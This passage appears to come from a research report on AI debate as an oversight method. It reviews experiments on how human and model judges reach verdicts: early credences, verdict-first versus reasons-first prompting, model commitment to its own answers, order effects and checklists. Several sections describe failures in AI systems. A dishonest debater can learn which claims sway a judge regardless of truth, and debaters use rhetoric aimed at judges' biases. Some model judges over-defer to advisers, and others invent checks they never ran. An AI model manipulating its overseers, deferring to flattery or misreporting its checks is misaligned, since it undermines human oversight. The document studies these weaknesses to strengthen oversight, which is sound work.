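Until someone runs such an experiment, there is a modest case against asking human judges for an early verdict unless the answer will be used. The experiments on simple tasks suggest that asking early could do harm, but the debate experiments suggest that any harm is too small to stop judges listening.

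### Should the debaters see the judge's credence?

Researchers who collect early credences also have to decide whether to show them to the debaters. Michael and colleagues showed them, while Carro and colleagues kept the judges' first answers hidden.

The main argument for showing debaters the judge's probabilities is that they can respond to what the judge thinks. If the judge jumps from 50% to 80% for Alaska after one of Alice's claims, Bob knows which claim he needs to rebut. Michael and colleagues first tried debates in which the judge didn't communicate with the debaters at all. The debaters couldn't always tell whether they had refuted a point, and some kept repeating the same arguments. Honest debaters also tended to overestimate how convincing they had been, so the debates often ended too early.

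These trials left out the judge's questions and comments as well as the credences, so we can't tell which of these the debaters needed. A comment like "I don't see how the passport would arrive in time" is much more useful to Bob than a credence like "60% Alaska".

The main argument against having the judge report a credence after every round is that Alice sees it too. If the credence jumps after a misleading claim, she learns that the claim worked and can build on it. Over many training debates, she could learn which kinds of claim move judges most, whether or not they are true. She already learns some of this from the verdict, but with a credence after every round she can tell much more precisely which speech worked.

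Rahman and colleagues compared debaters who knew the judge's background and beliefs with debaters who didn't. The judges in this comparison were models playing people. They were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters had this information and 77.3% when they didn't. It is mildly reassuring that accuracy didn't fall, perhaps because the honest debater could use the information as well as the dishonest one. But a fixed description reveals much less than a running credence, and nobody had trained these debaters to exploit the judge.

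Showing credences to the debaters might also make judges less willing to change them. Kerr and MacCoun's juries seemed to find it harder to abandon a position that others had seen. Two AI systems are probably a less intimidating audience than eleven jurors, but a human judge who has told both debaters "90% Alaska" could still feel awkward writing "40%" one round later.

A reasonable compromise would be for judges to keep their credences private but share their questions and doubts with the debaters. Michael and colleagues' judges found something similar useful in consultancy: when they described how the other answer might be true, consultants tried harder to find evidence against it, which gave the judges more chances to catch a lie. Alice could still learn something from the judge's questions, but she wouldn't see exactly how far each of her claims had moved the judge.

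## Does an early answer commit a model judge?

An early answer can make a model judge less likely to change its verdict, at least when the model can still see that answer. In tests with simple factual questions, a model changed its answer less than half as often when its first answer was visible as when researchers had hidden it. Researchers can make this comparison with models because they can delete a model's answer and ask again, but they can't make a human judge forget an answer.

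A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each one based on everything in its context, which includes its instructions, the debate transcript and whatever it has written so far. If a judge writes "Bali" and then explains why, every word of the explanation depends partly on its having written "Bali". People who name an answer usually go on to defend it, and models learn from what people write, so the most likely continuation is an argument for Bali.

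This could affect a judge that gives its verdict before its reasons in a single reply, or one that answered before the debate and still has that answer in its context at the end. A judge that has written nothing might have a related problem if it already leans so strongly towards Bali that its reasoning only justifies that choice. Researchers can prompt a judge to give its reasons first, and they can delete an earlier answer, but a leaning is much harder to remove.

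### Verdict first or reasons first

*LLM as a Scorer* (2024), a paper on rating dialogues, points out that a model's written reasons can influence its score only if they come before it. *Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation* (2024) gives the usual argument for putting the reasons first, which is that a model may otherwise give an essay the wrong score and then justify it.

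The early evidence didn't fit this argument neatly. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, found that ChatGPT's ratings agreed better with people's when it had to rate a text and then explain the rating than when it gave only a number. The explanations can't have improved the ratings, because ChatGPT wrote them afterwards, but the request for an explanation may have changed how it rated the text.

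Giving reasons before a score can also make the score worse, as it did slightly for ChatGPT in *Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation* (2023). ChatGPT's comments on different texts were similar and mostly negative, and its scores seemed to depend more on the comments than on the texts, so they were low and close together. Similarly, if a debate judge's review leaves out Bob's point about the expedited passport service, its verdict may ignore that point too.

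More recent tests have found only small differences. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) compared the two orders on a fact-checking task, with these results:

| Model | Accuracy, verdict first | Accuracy, reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| LLaDA-8B | 86.2% | 89.0% |

In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model agreed more closely with human raters when it gave its score before its explanation. This also cut token use from about 150 tokens per judgement to 10, because the researchers only needed the score.

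Other researchers have compared giving reasons first with giving none. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that most judges became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without explaining it. On harder comparisons, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly. However, a judge can be consistently wrong, so these results don't show how accurate the verdicts were. As mentioned earlier, Kenton and colleagues' model judges gained no accuracy from reasoning step by step.

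None of this shows that giving reasons before the verdict is generally more accurate, but it still seems the better default when a weak judge faces a hard question, which is the situation AI debate is meant for. Reasons written first can also affect the verdict. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), models graded Thai bar-exam essays by returning a grade tier, then a score, then a paragraph of justification. That paragraph shows how the model defends the score, which may not be how the model arrived at it.

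Reasoning models complicate the comparison because they write out their thinking before they reply. A reply that opens with "Bali" may follow thousands of tokens of argument. *SLMJury* (2026), which compares one-word verdicts with reasoned ones, notes that models that always think first use up a ten-token limit before they reach a verdict. For reasoning models, it should matter much less whether the visible reply starts with the verdict or the evidence.

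A prompt can also ask for evidence first without giving the judge room to work through it. The "evidence-first" prompt in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) asks the judge to check the factual support internally and then return a single letter. Unlike a jury that goes through the evidence aloud, a model that writes nothing before the letter has to do all its checking in the computation that produces the letter.

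### When the judge revises its own verdict

The closest thing to a straw poll within one reply is a judge that states a verdict, gives its reasons and then states a final verdict. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied judges that compared two responses and named the better one by letter. The judges opened with one letter but chose the other after reasoning in 0% to 5.5% of pairs, depending on the judge and the test.

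Judges rarely overturned their first letter, but that doesn't show that the letter committed them. A judge may keep its first answer because it has to defend that answer or because the answer was right. A jury's first ballot raises the same difficulty, since it would predict the verdict even if it influenced no one. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to vary whether the judge can see its first answer while keeping everything else the same.

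### When the judge can see its earlier answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. The model answered with one letter. It then received advice supposedly from another model, with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could have it agree, disagree or give no answer. They left Gemma's first answer visible in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

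Gemma changed its answer this often:

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| No answer | about 12% | 0% |
| Agreed | nearly 0% | 0% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

(The 12% is not a reported figure but follows from the others.)

The trials without advice are the cleanest test, because the model learned nothing new between its two answers. It sometimes gave a different second answer when it couldn't see its first, since its answers are partly random, but it never did when the first answer was visible. Seeing the first answer also raised its confidence, from almost exactly right on average to 21 percentage points too high.

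Kumaran and colleagues checked whether Gemma was just copying the letter of its earlier answer. They gave it a trivial task, picking the even number out of two, and sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the substituted answer 74.5% of the time but its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time, so its final answer still depended on the question.

In another test, Gemma was told that the visible answer came from a different model, and the effect vanished. Gemma changed its answer 33.2% of the time when the earlier answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The model seems to favour an answer because it is its own, which fits commitment better than anchoring on any answer in the context.

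### Overreacting to disagreement

Kumaran and colleagues found a second bias, which works against the first. When the adviser disagreed and the first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have. When the adviser agreed, it moved only 1.1 times as far as it should have.

For example, suppose a judge is 80% confident in Bali, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time recommends Alaska. By Bayes' rule, the judge's confidence in Bali should become:

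(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

The judge should still choose Bali. A judge that moved 2.58 times as far would fall to about 37% and switch to Alaska.

Gemma even followed advice that was no better than chance. When an adviser who was right half the time on two-way questions disagreed and the first answer was hidden, Gemma switched more than half the time unless it had started out at least 77% confident. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have made models too deferential, but they don't think this is the whole explanation because they would expect a deferential model to overreact to agreement too.

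The two biases partly cancel when the model can see its first answer. After the adviser disagreed, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was on average 30 points too low if that answer was hidden, and about 9 points too high if it was visible. In nearly every round of an AI debate, one side disagrees with the judge's current view, so we can't assume that hiding the judge's earlier answer would help.

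It is unclear how large either bias would be in a debate. Gemma was given only a one-letter answer as advice, with an accuracy figure, whereas a debate judge reads arguments from both sides and can usually reason before answering. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also favored answers that were visible to them, but all these models are much less capable than those of 2026.

Models that argue for a side seem to grow more confident too. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate policy questions and privately state their chance of winning after each speech. Their average confidence rose from 72.9% to 83.3% over three rounds, although only one side can win. Even when the debaters were told that their chance was exactly 50%, their average rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

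This experiment had no condition that hid a debater's earlier speeches, so we can't tell whether the speeches caused the rise. The rise is still a good reason not to let a debater judge its own debate. It is also a reason to be wary of asking a judge to write a long defence of a provisional verdict, since that would put the judge in much the same position as a debater.

### A leaning before any reasoning

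A judge that writes its reasons first may already have settled on a verdict. The clearest example is LLaDA, one of the three models in *Reasoning or Rationalization?* LLaDA is a diffusion model, which starts with a blank reply and fills in words over several steps, not necessarily from left to right, so researchers can see when it fills in the verdict. Even when the prompt asked for the justification first, LLaDA filled in the verdict within the first few steps, well before it had finished the justification.

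This explains why the order in the prompt made little difference to LLaDA, but it may not apply to most judges. An ordinary language model asked for reasons first has to write them before it can give a verdict. It could internally lean towards one verdict from the start, but LLaDA's behaviour doesn't show that it does. The task was also fairly easy, which according to the paper may have let LLaDA commit to an answer without much deliberation.

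The evidence about ordinary models is indirect and mixed. Villuri and colleagues found that taking the judge's first token as its verdict, instead of waiting for it to finish, changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in seven of ten conditions. These judges apparently had much of what they needed for their verdicts before they wrote any reasons. But ChatGPT's scores shifted when it wrote its comments first, and weaker judges became less consistent without an explanation, so the reasoning must have affected at least some of those verdicts.

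An evidence-first prompt therefore guarantees only that the judge *writes* about the evidence first. The judge may already have chosen a verdict, like the mock jurors who wrote one down before deliberating, and only be delaying the announcement. If it leans towards Bali from the start, it might describe Bob's arguments in detail, dismiss Alice's in a sentence and then conclude that the evidence favours Bali.

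Researchers could test for this by editing the review before the judge gives its verdict. For instance, they could delete the strongest point for Bali or replace it with a strong point for Alaska. If the verdict changes, the review affects it. If the verdict almost never changes, it was probably already fixed, and a longer review would use more compute without improving it.

### Model judges in AI debates

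Carro and colleagues repeated their debate experiment with models as judges. Each model chose a statement before and after the debate, as the human judges had. In some runs the researchers also gave the judge a belief to start with, which could be true or false. Accuracy before and after the debate was as follows:

| Judge | No belief given | True belief given | False belief given |
|---|---|---|---|
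| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% → 90.40% | 86.36% → 99.49% | 16.67% → 5.56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% → 95.96% | 98.99% → 100% | 6.06% → 7.58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% → 91.33% | 96.97% → 100% | 3.54% → 20.20% |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% → 84.85% | 89.90% → 94.95% | 17.68% → 26.77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% → 78.95% | 91.41% → 93.43% | 13.13% → 8.08% |

When the models were not given a belief, only GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant, as Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not significant after Carro and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The models also had much less room to improve than the human judges, who started at 41.3%. Most of the relevant facts were probably in the models' training data.

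The models did change their minds. The percentages imply that GPT-5.2 corrected 13 of its 30 wrong first answers and abandoned only 2 of its 168 right ones. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 5 of 28 and abandoned 17 of 162. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10 of 16 but also abandoned 11 right answers. The human judges corrected 19 of 54. These numbers are small, but there is no sign that giving a first answer generally stops a model from changing it. Claude's main problem seems to have been that it abandoned right answers.

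We can't tell how much the first answer kept any of these judges from changing their answers. The prompt that Carro and colleagues published for single judges includes the judge's pre-debate answer and an instruction to take it into account. It is unclear whether they used this wording when they hadn't given the judge a belief, and they did not compare a visible first answer with a hidden one.

The smaller judges did worse, mostly because of the order of the arguments, which can affect judges like these far more than any early answer. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after it read the debates. It was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first in each round, and only 27.3% when that argument came second. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%.

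### Why an induced belief isn't a straw poll

When Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a belief, debate tended to move it further towards that belief. When the final question was the one debated, judges with a true belief became slightly more accurate and judges with a false one slightly less, but neither change was significant. The shifts were larger when the final question was a different one on the same topic, with accuracy rising from 88.89% to 96.46% for judges with a true belief and falling from 14.65% to 5.56% for those with a false one. These larger shifts were significant only without a correction for multiple comparisons.

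The same pattern appeared in seven further sets of runs, in which judges read a debate alone before deliberating or having their answers combined. Most of those judges were also copies of Claude. Only 4 of the 14 shifts were significant after correction, but all 14 were toward the belief the judges had been given. The pattern doesn't hold for every model, since debate made GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro more accurate even when they had started with a false belief.

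Carro and colleagues put a belief in the judge's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, and told the judge to "respond authentically from this perspective throughout all interactions." Claude was right about 85% of the time without such a belief and 13% of the time with a false one. It still knew the subject but was playing an assigned part. A straw poll records an opinion the judge already has, with no instruction to keep it, so Claude's results aren't evidence that a judge who states an early opinion will cling to it.

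A closer human equivalent would be an actor told to play someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed. If the actor still doubts them after a debate, this might only mean that he is good at following directions. Carro and colleagues also gave the judge conflicting instructions, telling it to hold the belief but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that some of their results may reflect how models handle this conflict more than how models change their beliefs.

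The assigned belief did not completely determine Claude's verdicts. In consultancy, with only one speaker, accuracy fell from 92% to 75% for judges assigned a true belief and rose from 11% to 21% for judges assigned a false one, so both groups moved away from their assigned belief. Perhaps this is because a debate always contains some arguments for that belief, which a judge playing a part can use, while a lone consultant arguing against it supplies none.

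Inducing a belief in a model is a reasonable way to study how it would judge if it were wrong about a whole subject. To study early commitment, researchers should instead let the judge form its own first answer and then vary only whether it can see that answer.

### What a fresh context can remove

A fresh context is a new conversation in which the judge receives the question and the debate but none of its earlier replies, so it does not see its previous answer, its stated confidence or any reasons it gave for them. Researchers can ask for a prior credence in one conversation and a verdict in another, and still compare the two.

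They can collect running credences in the same way, by giving one copy of the judge the first round, another copy the first two rounds, and so on. This takes more reading, because each copy starts from the beginning of the debate. A three-round debate takes six rounds of reading instead of three, and a ten-round debate takes 55 instead of ten.

The earlier answer can still reach a fresh copy of the judge through the transcript. If the debaters saw that the judge was at 70% for Bali, Bob might write that the judge is right to favour it, and the fresh copy would read this. A summary that the judge wrote earlier could also reflect its leaning. To prevent this, researchers would have to hide the early credences from the debaters and give the fresh copy the original speeches instead of a summary.

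Measuring a model's credence also takes some care. The quickest method is to look at the probabilities it gives to "A" and "B" as its first token, before it writes anything. But Villuri and colleagues found that three Qwen3 judges would have started with something other than a verdict in 12% to 49% of pairs. When the researchers forced a choice in such cases, the judge mostly picked whichever response came first. Its choice flipped 89.7% of the time when they swapped the two responses, compared with 47.5% when the judge could finish writing. A researcher might mistake the probabilities in these cases for the judge's prior opinion when they mainly reflect the order of the responses.

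A fresh context also doesn't change the model's training, so the new copy will often form the same first impression and make the same mistakes. It will also receive any belief stated in the system prompt. Gemma's overreaction to disagreement was worst when its first answer was hidden.

A judge can be biased in how it reads even when it has given no earlier answer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, so they had no earlier verdict or written reasons to influence them. Each showed bias in at least three of twelve tests, and all eight changed verdicts when the two responses swapped places, despite instructions to ignore the order. When the researchers rewrote the better response in an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from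 99% to 42%.

Ordinary language models from 2026, which explained their verdicts before giving them, showed less bias and hardly reacted to the swap. Written reasons may have helped, but the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

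## How should a judge work through a debate?

A judge who wants to start from the evidence, whether a person or a model, can work through a debate in five steps:

1. Before reading the speeches, list the claims that would decide the question. Add to the list if the debaters raise something important.
2. For each claim, record the evidence for it and the opponent's latest reply.
3. Check whatever can be checked, for instance by redoing a calculation.
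4. Weigh the claims together, according to how likely each one is and how much it would change the answer.
5. Only then give a credence.

Each step guards against a mistake that judges have made in experiments, but none of the experiments described here compared the whole procedure with ordinary judging. The best evidence is about checking, and it is mixed.

### One debate judged both ways

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether a week in Alaska or a week in Bali would cost a traveller less. Alice starts with the flights, which cost $400 to Alaska and $1,400 to Bali. Bob replies that a hotel room costs $200 a night in Alaska and $60 in Bali. Alice answers that hotels in Bali add 10% tax and that the traveller would need a new passport, which costs $150. Bob accepts both points, but says in the last speech that food costs $70 a day in Alaska and $25 in Bali. The debaters give sources for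 every price except those for food.

An evidence-first judge begins by listing what a trip costs, which is travel, rooms, food and any fees. The judge then fills in the list from the speeches and does the sums for seven days:

| Cost | Evidence and reply | Cheaper place |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | Sourced, and Bob doesn't dispute it | Alaska, by $1,000 |
| Rooms | Sourced, and Alice adds the tax | Bali, by $938 |
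| Passport | Sourced, and Bob accepts it | Alaska, by $150 |
| Food | No source, and Alice had no chance to reply | Bali, by $315 |

On these figures, Bali is $103 cheaper. But without the food, Alaska would be $212 cheaper, so the verdict depends on whether food costs at least $30 a day less in Bali. Bob says the difference is $45. If the judge thinks there is an 80% chance that the difference is at least $30, their credence in Bali should be about 80%. Better still, the judge could ask for one more round so Alice can reply.

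A verdict-first judge might settle on Alaska after the first speech, because $1,000 is a lot to make up. The judge then asks whether each new point is enough to overturn that verdict. The cheaper rooms aren't enough, since they save $980 at most. The tax and the passport seem to confirm Alaska. The food saves only $315, and Bob has no source for it. The judge picks Alaska, perhaps with 85% confidence.

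Both judges have read the same speeches, and they could agree on every price except the food. They reach different verdicts because the verdict-first judge tests Bob's two points one at a time, and neither can make up $1,000 alone. The evidence-first judge adds them up, and together they can. A verdict-first judge who started with Bali would have reached the more likely answer, but might not have noticed that it depends on a claim with no source.

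Costs are unusually easy to add up. In most debates, the judge has to weigh claims with no common unit, and putting them in a table can make a guess about their relative weight look more exact than it is.

### Does checking make verdicts more accurate?

The most detailed evidence comes from Elasky and colleagues. In their experiment, which used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, one model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its own solution and there was no critic.

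Most of the solutions were right, so a judge could get a respectable accuracy by accepting everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore scored judges by macro-F1. To calculate it, we first treat "right solutions" and "wrong solutions" as two classes and give the judge an F1 score for each:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of solutions the judge put in a class that belong there, and recall is the share of solutions in that class that the judge found. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. Suppose 75 out of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts all 100 has an accuracy of 75%, but its F1 is 0.86 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.43. A judge that accepts 70 of the right solutions and 10 of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 85% and a macro-F1 of 0.78.

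Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points (hundredths) in three of the five pairings of solver and judge, and made no significant difference in the other two. Elasky and colleagues also looked at how often judges who reached a correct verdict had done some checking of their own, such as tracing the program on an example:

| Solver and judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
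|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the last two pairings, the judges checked less when they had a critic. They tended to summarise the criticism as if it were testimony instead of testing it. The critics were also no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic knows better than the judge *and* the judge tests what the critic says.

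This is plausible, but the experiment can't show that both conditions matter, because they held together in three pairings and failed together in two. If a critic knows no more than the judge, even a careful judge has little to gain from the critic. Another model, Claude Opus, rated how much checking the judges had done, and nobody compared its ratings with a person's. The fall from 82% to 31% is probably too large to be a rating error, but the smaller differences may be rating errors.

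The successful judges checked almost as often without a critic, so checking alone can't explain their improvement. The critic seems to have given them something better to check. In one problem, the program had to decide whether a tree with certain properties was possible. Without a critic, the judge ran the examples that came with the problem, added one trivial case and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out that the program set its lower limit too low, the judge worked out the correct limit, made up a small case that neither debater had tried and found that the program got it wrong.

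Debate mainly helped these judges reject wrong solutions. The share of all verdicts that accepted a wrong solution fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share that rejected a correct one hardly changed. Reducing wrong acceptances is more useful for training, because a judge that accepts a wrong solution rewards the model for it.

Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the three successful pairings, judges who read only the solution and the critic's first message gave the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases. With the larger Qwen models, stopping after that first message cut the text from about 60,000 tokens per problem to 31,000.

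A judge who needs a single verdict on a problem like these could therefore reasonably stop after one criticism. But a critic can often fit everything that matters about a faulty program into one message, whereas in the holiday debate, Alice's tax and passport came up only in reply to Bob. A reply also helped in the training experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, when the judge could hardly solve the problems itself.

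### When checking goes wrong

Elasky and colleagues' original prompt ordered the judge to check the solution. It required the judge to trace an example, distrust the solver's defence, find a specific failing case before rejecting a solution, and lean towards accepting it when in doubt. They later removed all four instructions and ran the judges again.

Removing the instructions barely changed Qwen3.5-35B's macro-F1 with debate, which went from 0.83 to 0.85, but raised its score without a critic from 0.69 to 0.77. The gain from debate therefore fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, so about half of the original gain came from instructions that had made the judge worse at working alone. Removing them hardly affected the larger Qwen3.5-122B. gpt-oss-20B did worse without the instructions, by 5.5 points when judging debates, partly because it more often returned verdicts in a format the software couldn't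 read.

This is the closest these experiments come to testing a checklist, and it gives little support for using the same list with every judge. Elasky and colleagues removed the four instructions together, so we can't tell which ones helped or hurt.

Compulsory checking can backfire partly because models make up checks. In one debate, the solver and the critic both correctly said that a program worked. The judge overruled them on the grounds that the program would overwrite the last item in a list, although a line in the program prevented that. The judge then traced the same example twice and got a different wrong result each time.

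gpt-oss-20B made the opposite mistake. The critic had noticed that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge drew up a table of test cases and wrote that the program handled zero separately, which it didn't, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. The judge had also argued against something the critic said earlier and ignored its final point. Recording the latest reply to each claim might have prevented the second error, but not the first.

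A judge who can run the program should run it instead of imagining what it would do. The quotation checker in Khan and colleagues' experiment helped in a similar way, because judges only had to decide what a quotation proved.

Extra checking also helps with some mistakes more than others. In at least 89% of the cases where judges accepted a wrong solution to a visual puzzle, they had adopted the solver's idea of the rule and tested the solution only against that. Listing the deciding claims before reading the speeches is meant to prevent this. When judges rejected a right solution, they had usually done plenty of work but reasoned their way to a false objection. Telling them to work harder could produce more false objections.

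Elasky and colleagues suggest asking the judge to compare how the two sides see the problem, or to name the check that would best distinguish them. In the holiday debate, that check would be looking up food prices. This seems better than just telling the judge to be careful, because it directs the judge to the point the verdict depends on, but they haven't tested it.

### Mistakes that better judging can't fix

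Some wrong verdicts are mostly the debaters' fault. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts and the judges' explanations for every wrong verdict by a human judge. In debates, the most common problem was that the debater with the right answer argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations. In consultancy, judges most often went wrong because they failed to get the key quotations out of a consultant defending the wrong answer.

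A judge can't weigh a quotation that nobody has provided, but listing the claims that decide the debate could at least show that something is missing. That is a reason for the judge to keep their probability closer to 50%.

Kenton and colleagues asked model judges to reason step by step, showed them examples of the task, and presented the answers in both orders. None of these changes had much effect on accuracy. Both experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, so they are weaker evidence of what limits debate now. The debaters in particular should have improved since then.

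### Can a careful judge resist rhetoric?

Liu and colleagues tested how people judge debates in which one side tries to exploit a bias. They had AI models debate four detective stories, with one speaker accusing the real culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect. The speakers could interpret the facts but not invent any. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used rhetoric aimed at a common bias, such as the tendency to trust longer or more technical arguments. Each of 369 people read one debate, without seeing the story, and chose the suspect they thought was guilty, earning a small bonus if they were right.

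The shift of 8.6 percentage points mentioned earlier, towards the side using the rhetoric, has a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2 points. The four kinds of rhetoric had similar estimated effects, between 7 and 11 points, but none was statistically significant alone. Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and moved none the other way, so the result is about rhetoric that had already worked on some model. Training would also select whatever works on the judge, which makes this less of a limitation than it sounds.

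The rhetoric helped the true side as often as the false one in this experiment, so it didn't simply make people less accurate. The danger is that a judge rewards debaters for something unrelated to the truth. If both sides learned the same tricks, the effects on the verdict might roughly cancel, but the judge would still have trained both debaters to manipulate.

People were poor at noticing the rhetoric. They reported biased arguing in 55% of the debates that contained it and 49% of those that didn't. The 88 people who correctly identified which side had used it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Yet they were only about as accurate as everyone else (52% against 51%). This makes sense because discounting a side for its style helps when that side is wrong and hurts when it is right. A judge who spots a trick should check the claim behind it instead of marking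 the speaker down.

Of the 242 people whose explanations Liu and colleagues analysed, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Part of this gap arose because people cited physical evidence mostly in easier stories, and hardly anyone mentioned it in the two hardest. Nobody had told them to look at physical evidence, and its usefulness depended on the story. In a story about a stolen necklace, where marks left by high heels in a carpet pointed to the culprit, people who cited physical evidence were right 85% of the time, against 25% for others. In a story about a missing quarterback, they were right 63% of the time, against 76% for others.

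Relying on physical evidence didn't protect people from the rhetoric either. Those who did so chose the manipulated side 69% of the time, compared with 62% across everyone who explained a verdict in a manipulated debate. Both debaters could talk about the same piece of evidence, so a judge could focus on the heel marks and still accept a misleading account of what they meant.

### How far to trust the final credence

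Judges who feel sure are not always more reliable. In Liu and colleagues' study, participants who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half of the time. Khan and colleagues' human judges were much better calibrated. After reading a finished debate, they had at least 75% confidence in their answer for 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those.

Khan and colleagues trained their judges, screened them and gave them verified quotations, whereas Liu and colleagues' participants judged a single debate after one practice round. We can use a judge's credences to decide which verdicts to set aside, but only after comparing that judge's past credences with known answers. This check is still necessary when a judge follows the five steps, and filling in a careful table might even make the judge more confident without improving the verdict.

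### Who speaks first

The largest difference in Liu and colleagues' experiment came from speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the speaker accusing the real culprit went first, and 41% when that speaker went second. The gap was larger in the debates without manipulative rhetoric, at 75% against 32%, although only 72 people judged these.

However, the speaking order never changed within a story. The true side, which accused the actual culprit, went first in the quarterback and necklace stories and second in the other two. Among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the first pair and 51% and 29% in the second. People may have done better on the first pair because the true side opened, or because those stories were easier. Even if order made no difference, there would be a one in six chance that the true side opened in the two easiest of the four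 stories. So the experiment gives a reason to worry about speaking order, but not a good estimate of its effect.

The other results mentioned earlier conflict on which speaker has the advantage, or whether either does. It is safest to assume that order may matter for any particular judge, and that we can't predict which speaker it will favor.

To counter order effects in model judges, Khan and colleagues had each judge read every debate twice, with the debaters' positions swapped the second time. Suppose a judge gives Alaska 80% when Alice's speeches come first and 40% when Bob's do. The average is 60%, and the 40-point gap suggests that the judge's opinion depends heavily on the order. A judge that always chose the first speaker would average 50%, the right credence for a judge that has learned nothing.

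Judging a debate in both orders doubles the work and corrects only for the effect of order. If the judge believes the same false claim in both positions, both verdicts will be wrong. Kenton and colleagues' test of both orders also suggests that the average gain in accuracy may be small.

The remedy works best for simultaneous speeches, where neither speaker has seen the other's speech for that round. In a sequential debate, Bob's speech answers Alice's, so if it were moved first, the judge would read the reply before the speech it answers. The researchers would have to hold a new debate with Bob speaking first. Human judges also can't read the same debate afresh, but researchers can give each order to half of the judges. This stops order from favouring one side on average, but doesn't correct any one person's verdict.

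### Checklists, rubrics and round-by-round analysis

Liu and colleagues propose borrowing checklists from the courts and scoring rubrics from competitive debating. They report that checklists and similar aids have made court judges' decisions more consistent. This is useful if we want similar cases to get similar verdicts, but it doesn't show that the decisions are more often correct.

A checklist is best at preventing omissions. It could have stopped the verdict-first judge in the holiday debate from overlooking the food. But it takes time, and a judge who has to fill in every box may invent something to put there, as some of the models did with their checks. Researchers could test whether a checklist improves accuracy by randomly assigning judges to read the same debates with or without one. They should give both groups the same amount of time, because people might do better just by reading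 more slowly.

A scoring rubric goes further by giving points for qualities such as evidence, logic and replies to the other side. It makes judges apply the same standards, and it can show a debater where the argument was weak. But like any rule that rewards the better argument, it can favour the side with the wrong answer. In the holiday debate, Alice gave a source for every price she mentioned and Bob didn't, so a rubric might well favour Alice even though Bali is probably cheaper. Liu and colleagues used a debating rubric to screen their debates and kept only those in which both sides met its standard, so every speaker who accused an innocent person had met it too. A rubric may be a good way to throw out incompetent debates, but its total score is a poor guide to which answer is right.

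A judge can also analyse a debate one speech at a time. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) built *Debatrix*, a system in which a language model goes through the speeches in order, taking notes and assessing several aspects of each, before choosing a winner. This should help with long debates, where a model that reads everything at once may miss a reply in the middle, but it requires many more model calls than a single reading.

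*Debatrix* predicted the winners of real debates better than a model that judged them directly. But those debates were won by persuading human judges or voters, so predicting the winner is different from finding the true answer. An AI judge that learned to predict popular verdicts might also become susceptible to popular rhetoric. The running notes could also bias the model's reading of later speeches if an early note records who is ahead. It would be safer to limit the notes to claims, evidence and replies, and not mention a winner until the last speech is over.

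## What does a single judge lack that a jury has?

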